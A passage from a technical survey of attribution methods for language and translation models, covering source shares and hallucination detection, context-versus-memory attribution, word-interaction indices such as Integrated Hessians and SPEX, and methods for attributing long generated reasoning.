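Models trained on more sentence pairs had higher source shares and more concentrated source relevance. In *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, Tourni and Wijaya (2023) used the same kind of LRP on translation between English and French, Gujarati or Kazakh, and found the opposite for the source share, which was high in models trained on little data. Their models started from pretrained language models, and some also learned from machine-translated text, so the two studies are not directly comparable. A high source share evidently doesn't guarantee a good translation, since their English–Kazakh models trained on 22,000 pairs scored below 3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

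Both studies found that contributions do not change steadily during training. In Voita and colleagues' model trained on 1 million pairs, the source share first fell and relevance became more concentrated, then both trends reversed. In a third, much slower stage, the source share fell again while source relevance kept spreading out. The division among tokens was close to its final state after about 20,000 of about 57,000 training batches. With 20 million pairs, a fourth stage followed in which relevance slowly became more concentrated again.

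### What a share of influence means

Voita and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which counts only positive evidence. This affects the totals for source and prefix as well as the scores of single tokens. In the earlier example of a neuron whose inputs contribute +3, +1 and −2, the +3 and the −2 might come from the source and the +1 from the prefix.

| Rule | Source share | Prefix share |
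|---|---|---|
| basic (epsilon near zero) | 50% | 50% |
| gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 67% | 33% |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 75% | 25% |
| $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Every row uses the same neuron, so a claim that the source supplied 75% of a prediction holds only under the rule used to calculate it. Voita and colleagues chose their rule by looking at heat maps, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

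Comparing shares from different models or prefixes under one rule is safer, and most of their findings are such comparisons. These comparisons can still mislead if the amount of negative evidence changes. When a prefix is unrelated to the source, some source tokens may count against the word the model prefers. The rule gives these tokens zero, so a low source share can mean either that the prefix outweighed the source or that the model barely used the source.

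The method also takes the prefix as given. In normal use, the model generates the prefix based on the source, so some of the prefix's contribution originally came from the source. The source share can therefore fall as the sentence proceeds even if every word of the translation depends on the source.

### Does a low source share cause hallucinations?

An unrelated prefix only imitates a hallucination, because the model didn't write it. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) applied the same LRP rule to hallucinations that a model produced itself. They added misspellings, stray capitals or an extra token to English sentences, and kept 2,200 cases in which a reasonable Chinese translation turned into something entirely different. The source share was about 0.1 higher in these hallucinations than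 in the original translations, though it should have been lower if a low source share caused them.

Unlike normal translations, the hallucinations also had much of their source relevance on a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning. The distribution over source tokens hardly changed from one translated word to the next, whereas in a normal translation it shifts as the model works through the sentence.

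Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these patterns and tested it on hallucinations from unaltered text. They measured its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation (0.5 is chance). The classifier reached 0.914 for German–English and 0.965 for English–Chinese, compared with 0.701 and 0.686 for a version using attention weights. Removing the measure of how little the distribution changes lowered the LRP classifier's AUC to 0.766 and 0.800.

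Other work supports the original idea. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which extends ALTI to encoder-decoder models. For each decoder layer, ALTI+ estimates how much of its output comes from the encoder and how much from the prefix, then combines these shares over all the paths back to the input tokens. When the researchers induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, the source share fell. It was also low in translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa, for which the model had little training data. However, ALTI+ stops before the step that turns the final vector into logits, so it can't explain why the model chose one word over another.

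Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that arose without tampering. The data were 3,415 German–English translations that earlier researchers had selected as likely to be faulty. Annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all the words in each translation. They compared this average with the model's length-adjusted log-probability for the translation and with LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences in different languages. Precision here is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

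| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ source share | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

Source share was more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting fully detached hallucinations, in which nothing in the translation corresponds to the source. It was not clearly better when all types of hallucination were included, possibly because an average over the whole translation can hide a few invented words.

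Dale and colleagues also used the source share to choose between alternative translations of the same sentence. In human evaluation, this cut the rate of hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 and raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49%. Choosing by LaBSE instead raised that share to 56%.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) later tested whether such results hold beyond one language pair. For *HalOmi*, professional translators annotated a multilingual model's output in 18 translation directions. Log-probability detected hallucinations in whole sentences more consistently than ALTI+, though token contributions did better for single words. A variant that measures how much the translation uses each source token detected omitted content best. The study also found that results from artificially induced errors are unlikely to carry over to natural ones. This might explain some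 of the conflict between Xu and colleagues' results on altered sentences and the other findings, as might the difference between LRP and ALTI+.

This evidence supports treating a low source share as a sign of severe hallucination more than as its cause. Unusual input could both weaken the information from the source and produce a bad translation, without one causing the other. Choosing between finished translations doesn't test for causation, because it doesn't change how the model uses the source. Minimum risk training comes closer, since it raises the source share and reduces hallucinations, but it changes the whole model. A direct test would strengthen or weaken the flow of source information through a fixed model and count the resulting hallucinations.

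### Answers from a document or from memory

Many language models now answer questions using retrieved documents, and users want to know whether an answer came from those documents or from training. Source and prefix shares can't show this because they always add up to 1 over the input tokens, which leaves no share for knowledge stored in the weights. If a model reproduced a memorised sentence, LRP would still divide all the relevance among the input tokens.

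Removal methods have a related problem, since a passage can score near zero when the model already knows its content. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite and three other methods by training models on knowledge that the context also contained. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between each method's rankings before and after this training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores also didn't distinguish passages the model had trained on from those it hadn't.

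Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure because the passage still supports the answer. But if the model no longer needs the passage, a low score correctly measures the effect of removing it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages, for example changing the start of the French Revolution from 1789 to 1763, and asked the model the question again. They counted an answer as coming from the document if it gave the new fact, and from memory if it repeated the old one. Across six models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

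The rate depended on how far they moved the date.

| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model probably rejects a wildly wrong date more easily, so the altered text may itself have caused some of this reliance on memory. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14B model's answer included both dates and a note that the source seemed wrong. The test shows whether a model follows the document or its memory when the two conflict, but they may have agreed before the document was altered.

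Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting when a model answers from memory, without changing the documents. Checking whether the passages supported the answer did no better than chance. Removing one passage at a time gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67. The best method compared the model's predictions with and without the documents at the disputed token, and its AUC averaged 0.79. It relied mainly on the predictions made without documents, so it detected whether the model could answer from memory rather than whether it had done so. They judged it too inaccurate to act on.

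*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) similarly compares a model's internal vectors with and without the context. In nine model variants, the difference between these vectors depended on whether the document was in the training data. This reveals earlier exposure to a document, but it doesn't establish which source produced a particular answer.

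## Measuring how words act together

A single score per word can't show that two words changed each other's effect. On the "not bad" function, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 1.5 to "not" and 0 to "bad". They would give the same scores for $f = 1.5n$, a function that ignores "bad". The scores don't show redundancy either. "Superb" and "wonderful" get 0.5 each, just as they would if each word added 0.5 independently of the other.

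An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For two words, we can compute it from four versions of the text:

$$\Delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

For "not" and "bad", $\Delta$ is 1.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 4, the coefficient of the product term. For "superb" and "wonderful", $\Delta$ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second word adds nothing once the first is present. In a longer text, $\Delta$ also depends on which other words are present, and methods differ in how they combine the resulting values.

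### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores

Integrated Hessians, by Janizek and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients twice. An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so the second application can use the first score as its target. For example, the first application computes the credit for "not", and the second divides that credit between "not" and "bad".

For any values of $n$ and $b$, with an empty review as the reference, the score of "not" is

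$$\phi_n = n\int_0^1 (-0.5 + 4\alpha b)\,d\alpha = -0.5n + 2nb$$

The derivative of $\phi_n$ with respect to $b$ is $2n$, which rises from 0 to 2 from the empty review to the full one. Its average is 1, so "bad" accounts for 1 of the credit for "not". The derivative with respect to $n$ is $-0.5 + 2b$, which averages 0.5, so "not" accounts for 0.5. Applying the same steps to the credit for "bad", $\phi_b = -2b + 2nb$, gives 1 for "not" and −1 for "bad".

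| Credit for | due to "not" | due to "bad" | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "bad" | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The general formula needs second derivatives, which measure how fast one derivative changes as another input changes. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian. Differentiating the score of input $i$ with respect to input $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

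The factor $\alpha$ appears because moving $x_j$ by some amount moves a point partway along the line by only a fraction of that amount. The second application averages this expression over points at a fraction $\beta$ of the way to the input, where the distance $x_i - x'_i$ has shrunk to $\beta(x_i - x'_i)$. For two different inputs, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

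For "not" and "bad", the second derivative is 4 everywhere and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, which gives the 1 in each of the two cells. When $i = j$, there is an extra term because $\phi_i$ also contains $x_i$ as a factor:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

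with both derivatives taken at $x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')$.

Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, each row of the table adds up to that word's score, and the whole table adds up to the change in the target:

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = \phi_i, \qquad \sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij} = f(x) - f(x')$$

Janizek and colleagues call the second equation interaction completeness. The table is also symmetric for smooth functions, so the influence of "bad" on the credit for "not" equals the influence of "not" on the credit for "bad".

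### Where part of the interaction goes

The diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ is the main effect of input $i$, which Janizek and colleagues describe as what remains of its score after subtracting all its interactions. This can differ from the word's effect on its own. "Not" alone lowers the invented score by 0.5, but its main effect is +0.5.

The difference comes from the product term. The first application of Integrated Gradients gives each word 2 of the 4, and the second divides each 2 equally again. Every cell of the table gets 1, so the two main effects include half of the interaction. With three words and $f = xyz$, no word or pair has any effect without the rest, but Integrated Hessians still gives 1/9 to every cell, including the three main effects.

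Game theory offers indices that keep the whole interaction together. The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta$ over the sets $T$ of other words that might be present:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \not\ni i,j} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

where $n$ is now the number of words. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set $T$ the same weight. The Shapley–Taylor index uses other weights so that its scores add up to the output, and it does not credit a pair's interaction to the single words in it. The table compares three methods on "not bad".

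| Method | "not" | "bad" | The pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | −1 | 2 (1 in each cell) | 1.5 |
| Shapley values with the Shapley interaction index | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index for pairs | −0.5 | −2 | 4 | 1.5 |

Only the Shapley–Taylor index recovers the three coefficients of the function. Janizek and colleagues object that its scores for pairs and single words have no fixed relation to the words' Shapley values, whereas each row of Integrated Hessians sums to a familiar attribution score. They consider the choice between the two methods subjective. But for a reader who wants to know what "not" does without "bad", the Shapley–Taylor index gives the right answer and Integrated Hessians gives the wrong sign.

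*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020) introduced a rival method, Archipelago, and reported that its explanations were much easier to interpret than those of comparable methods, including Integrated Hessians. Janizek and colleagues object that the two methods measure different quantities. Archipelago first looks for words that interact by squaring $\Delta$ in two contexts, which removes the sign. It then groups these words and scores each group by its total effect. The group "not bad" would score 1.5, which includes the words' separate effects, while the interaction between them is 4.

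### Functions with bends and flat stretches

Janizek and colleagues illustrate their method with a network trained on XOR, a function that is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low otherwise. The output is the same when both inputs are on as when both are off, and Integrated Gradients gives each input 0 in either case. Integrated Hessians also gives 0 in every cell when both inputs are off, but when both are on, it gives 5.48 for each main effect and −5.48 for each of the two interaction cells. Each input would raise the output on its own, but together their effects cancel.

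An older approach takes the second derivative at the input, without averaging along a path. It misses this interaction because the trained network's output has levelled off at all four combinations of inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero.

Networks built with ReLU have a worse problem, because their second derivatives are zero along the straight stretches and don't exist at the bends. The function for "superb" and "wonderful" is also piecewise linear, so computing the double integral from ordinary second derivatives would give an interaction of zero, although the two words are fully redundant.

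Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that follows it closely:

$$\text{softplus}_s(x) = \frac{1}{s}\log\big(1 + e^{sx}\big)$$

A larger $s$ makes the curve sharper. At $x = 0$, where ReLU is 0, softplus is 0.69 for $s = 1$ and 0.07 for $s = 10$. Softplus replaces ReLU after training, so the network needs no retraining. For the redundant words, as $s$ grows, the interaction approaches −0.17 in each cell and each main effect approaches 0.67, for a total of 1. The sign is now right, but the two cells add up to −0.35 instead of −1, again because the main effects absorb the rest.

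A smoother curve also makes the integral easier to compute. Janizek and colleagues proved this for networks with one layer and observed it in random networks with five and ten layers. But smoothing moves the function further from the model under study, so users can't just choose the smallest $s$. In most of their problems, about 50 points were enough for the table to add up to approximately the right total, and they never needed more than 300. DistilBERT uses GELU, which is smooth, instead of ReLU, so its activation function doesn't need to be replaced.

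### Interactions in film reviews

Janizek and colleagues trained two sentiment classifiers on film reviews to show what interactions reveal about text. DistilBERT classified 90.7% of held-out reviews correctly. A small convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, classified 82% correctly. On "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence.

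Using zero embeddings as the reference, they computed interactions between embedding entries and added them up for each pair of words. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network's interactions were mostly negative, for example between "movie" and "bad". This fits the idea that only DistilBERT had learned negation, but DistilBERT's interactions range up to about 0.4 and the convolutional network's only up to about 0.0015. Five words give 20 interaction cells, so the interactions could change the convolutional network's output by at most about 0.03. The main effects, which the heat maps leave out, probably explain the convolutional network's mistake better.

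In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", DistilBERT's score for "painfully" was negative, but its interaction with "funny" was strongly positive. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", each adjective interacted negatively with "movie" and positively with the other adjectives. The positive interactions reflect redundancy. The model was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative and 99.84% confident with all four adjectives, so the adjectives share almost the same total and each contributes less.

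A fourth example shows why the definition of main effects matters. In a sentence praising a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast", the word "nonprofessional" had a positive score overall but a negative main effect. Janizek and colleagues conclude that the context outweighed the word's own negative meaning. That may be true, but a word's main effect can have the opposite sign to the effect it has on its own, as it does for "not". Running the model on "nonprofessional" without its context would show whether the word is negative on its own.

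Janizek and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, and nobody knows the true interactions inside either classifier. Some of the measured interactions also made little sense, such as a negative one between "a" and "good". They suggest that the training data may be too limited, or that the model uses interactions among three or more words, which pairwise interactions can't describe.

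### Tests with known interactions

To test the methods quantitatively, Janizek and colleagues used simulated data with known interactions. Each example had ten random numbers as features, and its label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions between pairs of features. A network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly, and each method then ranked the pairs.

They adapted a test called remove and retrain, which deletes the features a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it gets. Deleting both features of a pair would also remove their separate effects, so they instead multiplied the pair's term in the label by random noise. The error grows faster when the ranking is better. They tried five kinds of interaction, including products and maximums. Integrated Hessians did better than all the heuristic methods, including Archipelago's detection step, and about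 as well as the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices.

The 2020 version of the paper also directly measured how well each method ranked the interactions within single examples. This test used five features and two kinds of label. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | Products | Minimums and maximums |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
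| Second derivatives at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |

All three methods ranked the pairs perfectly for both kinds of label when the size of each interaction was averaged over all examples. A method can therefore find which pairs matter to a model in general and still describe a particular prediction badly. The correlation of 0.313 is the more worrying result for text, because people usually want to explain one prediction and the interactions are unlikely to be simple products.

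The main advantage of Integrated Hessians over the Shapley indices is speed. The computation for Integrated Hessians grows as $kd^2$, with $k$ points along the path and $d$ features, while the exact Shapley indices for all pairs need on the order of $2^d d^2$ runs. For 1,000 examples with 500 features each, even an estimate of the Shapley interaction index from 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was slower than several simpler methods when there were few features, but it became faster than most of them as the number of features grew, because graphics processors compute second derivatives in parallel.

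### From pairs to larger groups

A prompt of 20 words contains 190 pairs of words, and one of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Integrated Hessians measures interactions only between pairs. Applying Integrated Gradients a third time would measure them for groups of three, but Janizek and colleagues did not pursue this.

If only a few groups of words matter, it is unnecessary to check every group. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to raise the practical limit from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds the double negative as a group.

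SPEX represents the model's output on masked texts as a Fourier transform, a sum with one coefficient $F$ for every group of words. A group's coefficient is added if an even number of its words remain in the text and subtracted if an odd number remain. For the "not bad" function, the coefficients are −0.25 for the empty group, −0.75 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for the pair. With both words present, the sum is −0.25 + 0.75 − 0 + 1 = 1.5.

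The method finds the large coefficients without trying every group:

1. It runs the model on sets of masked texts, designed so that the coefficients of many groups collapse into a few sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one.
2. It changes each set of masks in a fixed pattern and runs the model again. A group's coefficient changes sign if the pattern affects an odd number of its words.
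3. The sequence of sign changes identifies the group. The masks follow an error-correcting code from telecommunications, so SPEX can identify the group even when noise garbles part of the sequence.
4. It uses the groups it has found to improve the estimates for the remaining sums, and repeats the search until nothing changes.

With the settings Kang and colleagues chose, this takes roughly $3{,}840 \log n$ runs for $n$ inputs, or tens of thousands of runs for 1,000 inputs. ContextCite, which ignores interactions, takes far fewer.

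Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B. They used the groups it found to predict the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each text. For long texts, these predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that score single inputs. For short texts, some older interaction indices came close but needed far more computation. Random masking hides about half of the words, so the test mostly measures whether SPEX can predict the model's behaviour on heavily masked texts. Kang and colleagues also removed the most influential inputs, which tests the explanation of the original text more directly, and SPEX again did better than the single-input methods on long texts.

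A newer approach trains a simple substitute for the model, called a proxy, and computes the interactions from the proxy. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use decision trees, which sort texts by whether particular words are present. Their method, ProxySHAP, runs the model on random subsets of the input and fits the trees to the outputs. Two words can interact in a tree only if the tree tests for both on the same path, so most pairs can be ruled out immediately, and computing the exact interactions of the rest takes little time. An earlier method, ProxySPEX, also used trees but extracted Fourier coefficients from them. That computation grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so ProxySPEX had to discard part of the result.

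Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, some with thousands of features, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. But the interactions it computes are those of the trees. To correct for this, users can estimate the interactions in the difference between the model and the proxy, and add them to the result:

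$$\text{interaction in the model} = \text{interaction in the proxy} + \text{interaction in the difference}$$

The estimate of the last term is noisy. Thies and colleagues prove that for groups of up to $k$ words, a bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of model runs. For triples in a text of 1,000 words, it would take far more than a million runs to make this bound small. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, so for long prompts people usually have to rely on the proxy alone.

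### Small changes to the prompt

Even interactions calculated exactly can be unstable. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They masked every combination of words in a question and its options, then calculated each group's effect by adding and subtracting the outputs, as in the formula for $\Delta$. In their examples, the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce the model's output, which supports the assumption behind SPEX.

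They then made trivial changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the cases they show where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Interactions among larger groups of words were generally less stable.

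Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, but part of it may come from the measure. The interaction of four words is calculated by adding eight of the model's outputs and subtracting eight others, so small changes in the outputs can add up to a large change in the interaction. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform partly because an earlier algorithm based on the same kind of sum had amplified noise. Any function of which words are masked can be written as a sum of interactions, so even a perfect match between that sum and the model's outputs doesn't show that the model reasons with those interactions.

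### Second derivatives in single-token scores

Thousands of interactions are hard to read, so some researchers put second-order information back into a single score for each token. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, do this for models that generate text from left to right. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

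$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flowing to the target position, calculated with a form of attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the value vectors. $I_i$ measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. $S_i$ is the second-order part, which HETA estimates by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, since the full Hessian is too large to compute. The user chooses the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

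The formula for $S_i$ uses only second derivatives between entries of the same token's embedding and omits those that link two tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues describe $S_i$ as capturing interactions. In the "not bad" function, the second derivatives with respect to $n$ alone and $b$ alone are both zero, so $S_i$ is zero for both words and omits the 4 that connects them. $I_i$ does depend on the other tokens, but only in the way leave-one-out does. The scores are never negative and don't add up to the output.

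HETA's test set has 2,000 paragraphs, each joining an irrelevant piece of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The test measures how much more of a method's score falls on the relevant words than on the story. HETA reached 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, compared with 3.35 to 3.78 for ReAGent, the next best method, and negative values for Integrated Gradients. These numbers are hard to interpret because, under the stated definition, each paragraph's scores add up to 1, so a method with no negative scores could not exceed 1. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking labeled the relevant words, so the test measures how well HETA's scores match two other models' labels of where the answer is, not whether the tested model used those words.

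## Attributing long generated answers

Most of the methods described so far explain a single next token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. An explanation of the answer therefore has to account for the model's own text as well as the user's.

### One target for a whole response

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ a response that the model has already written. The usual target is the summed log-probability of the response:

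$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t \in S} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The set $S$ contains the positions to explain, which can be the whole response or only the final answer. If $S$ covers every position, $F$ is the log probability that the model writes exactly this response. When researchers mask part of the prompt, they keep the original response instead of generating a new one, so a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in it.

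The choice of output tokens to score can reverse the ranking of prompt words. Suppose one prompt word raises the log-probability of each of 1,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01, perhaps by setting the tone, and has no effect on the answer. Another raises the probability of the answer token from 1% to 99%. The first word adds 10 to the log-probability of the full response, and the second adds 4.6. If only the answer is scored, the first word scores zero and the second ranks higher.

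### How reasoning absorbs the credit

A final answer often repeats something the model has just worked out, so methods that trace the answer back through the text give most of the credit to the reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this on Qwen3-8B with AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method described earlier, using a task that requires finding several facts scattered through a long text. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of fact-stating tokens that ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens fell from 26% to below 10% with extended reasoning, although the model answered correctly both with and without reasoning.

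The scores may be correct, because the answer depends directly on the last few steps. But a reader who is shown the last line of working learns little about which condition in a maths problem decided the answer.

For example, suppose an answer draws 0.1 of its credit from prompt word $p$ and 0.9 from a reasoning step. The step draws 0.6 of its own credit from $p$ and 0.4 from another prompt word, $q$. The direct scores give $q$ nothing. Following the paths through the step gives

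$$p: \; 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64, \qquad q: \; 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$$

### Adding up the paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply this calculation to whole responses. Their framework, CAGE, has four steps:

1. For each generated token, score all the earlier text with any single-token method.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each generated token's scores add up to 1. Store them in a matrix $G$.
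3. Add up the paths of every length: $C = G + G^2 + G^3 + \dots = G(I - G)^{-1}$.
4. Add the rows of $C$ that belong to the output being explained, and read off the scores of the prompt tokens.

$G$ holds the direct scores, $G^2$ holds the scores for paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because tokens depend only on earlier tokens. In the example, $G$ contributes 0.1 to $p$, and $G^2$ adds 0.54 to $p$ and 0.36 to $q$. Attention rollout multiplies matrices in much the same way, but across layers instead of generated tokens.

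Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the direct prompt scores, using five scoring methods and four Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems and measured the proportion of original sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 combinations of method and model. With removal scores on Qwen3-4B, the proportion rose from 0.19 to 0.44. This test assumes that each original sentence deserves about the same credit, but the models may not have used them equally. Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, which measure how fast the response's probability falls as the highest-scoring text is removed. CAGE did better in every one, but some gains were as small as 0.001.

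Because CAGE discards negative scores, it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. When Walker and Ewetz kept negative scores and didn't rescale, signs flipped from step to step and the numbers exploded. Rescaling also makes the prompt's scores for each output token add up to 1, even if the model would have given the same answer from memory.

Multiplying scores along paths can also credit the wrong parts of the prompt. Suppose one reasoning sentence states Anna's age and Ben's age, which come from different prompt sentences, and the answer uses only Ben's. Scores for whole sentences would credit both prompt sentences, including the one that gives Anna's age.

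### Scoring a span in one pass

CAGE needs a separate attribution for each generated token or sentence. According to Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token response. Their method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of text at once. It builds on ALTI and Information Flow Routes, which score a contribution by how close it is to the vector it helped produce.

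The saving comes from the way attention works. The vector $v_j$ that a head takes from source token $j$ is the same for every token that reads it, and only the attention weight $A_{ij}$ differs. The total contribution to a span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}$$

If two tokens in the span put weights of 0.2 and 0.3 on the same source, FlashTrace multiplies $v_j$ by 0.5 once. The computation no longer grows with the length of the span times the length of the context. However, FlashTrace sums the vectors before measuring them, so contributions that point in opposite directions at different positions can cancel.

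FlashTrace first attributes the answer to the prompt and reasoning tokens. In a second pass, it attributes the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it received in the first. It multiplies the second set of prompt scores by the share of credit that went to the reasoning, then adds them to the first set. In the example, this again gives 0.64 and 0.36. Pan and colleagues found that one extra pass was usually enough. But if reasoning tokens took 90% of the credit in both passes, only $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$ would have reached the prompt after two passes, and the scores would be more useful as a ranking than as shares of the output.

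Pan and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full calculation that traces every reasoning token separately. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the full calculation took 11.2 seconds and had a deletion score of 0.116, where lower is better. FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and scored 0.128. With 5,000 tokens to explain, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes applied token by token took over 38 minutes. For models that also read images, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) instead saves time by building one matrix of scores and reusing it for every generated token.

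Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the span, rather than a direct causal effect. Like CP-LRP, FlashTrace treats the attention weights as fixed, so a word that only affects those weights may get a low score.

### Comparing two complete runs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by the end-of-text token, keeping the response the same. It then divides the difference in the target between the two runs, $\Delta F$, among the replaced tokens.

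Because gradients describe only small changes, DeltaTrace replaces each local gradient with a secant slope, the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, used earlier to illustrate saturation, has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$. Its output rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so the secant slope is 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives $x$ the full credit of 1.

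When two changing quantities are multiplied, as attention weights and values are, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average of the other:

$$\Delta(ab) = \bar{b}\,\Delta a + \bar{a}\,\Delta b$$

On the "not bad" function, with an empty review as the reference, both averages are 0.5, so each word gets 2 of the 4 from the product term. "Not" then scores 1.5 and "bad" scores 0, the same as with Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Softmax has its own exact rule. If the attention scores change from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the first weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the rule assigns the whole increase of 0.38 to the score that changed.

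DeltaTrace multiplies these slopes together from the target back to the embeddings. If $m_i$ is the resulting slope for token $i$ and $\Delta e_i$ is the change in its embedding, then

$$\text{score}_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i \text{score}_i = \Delta F$$

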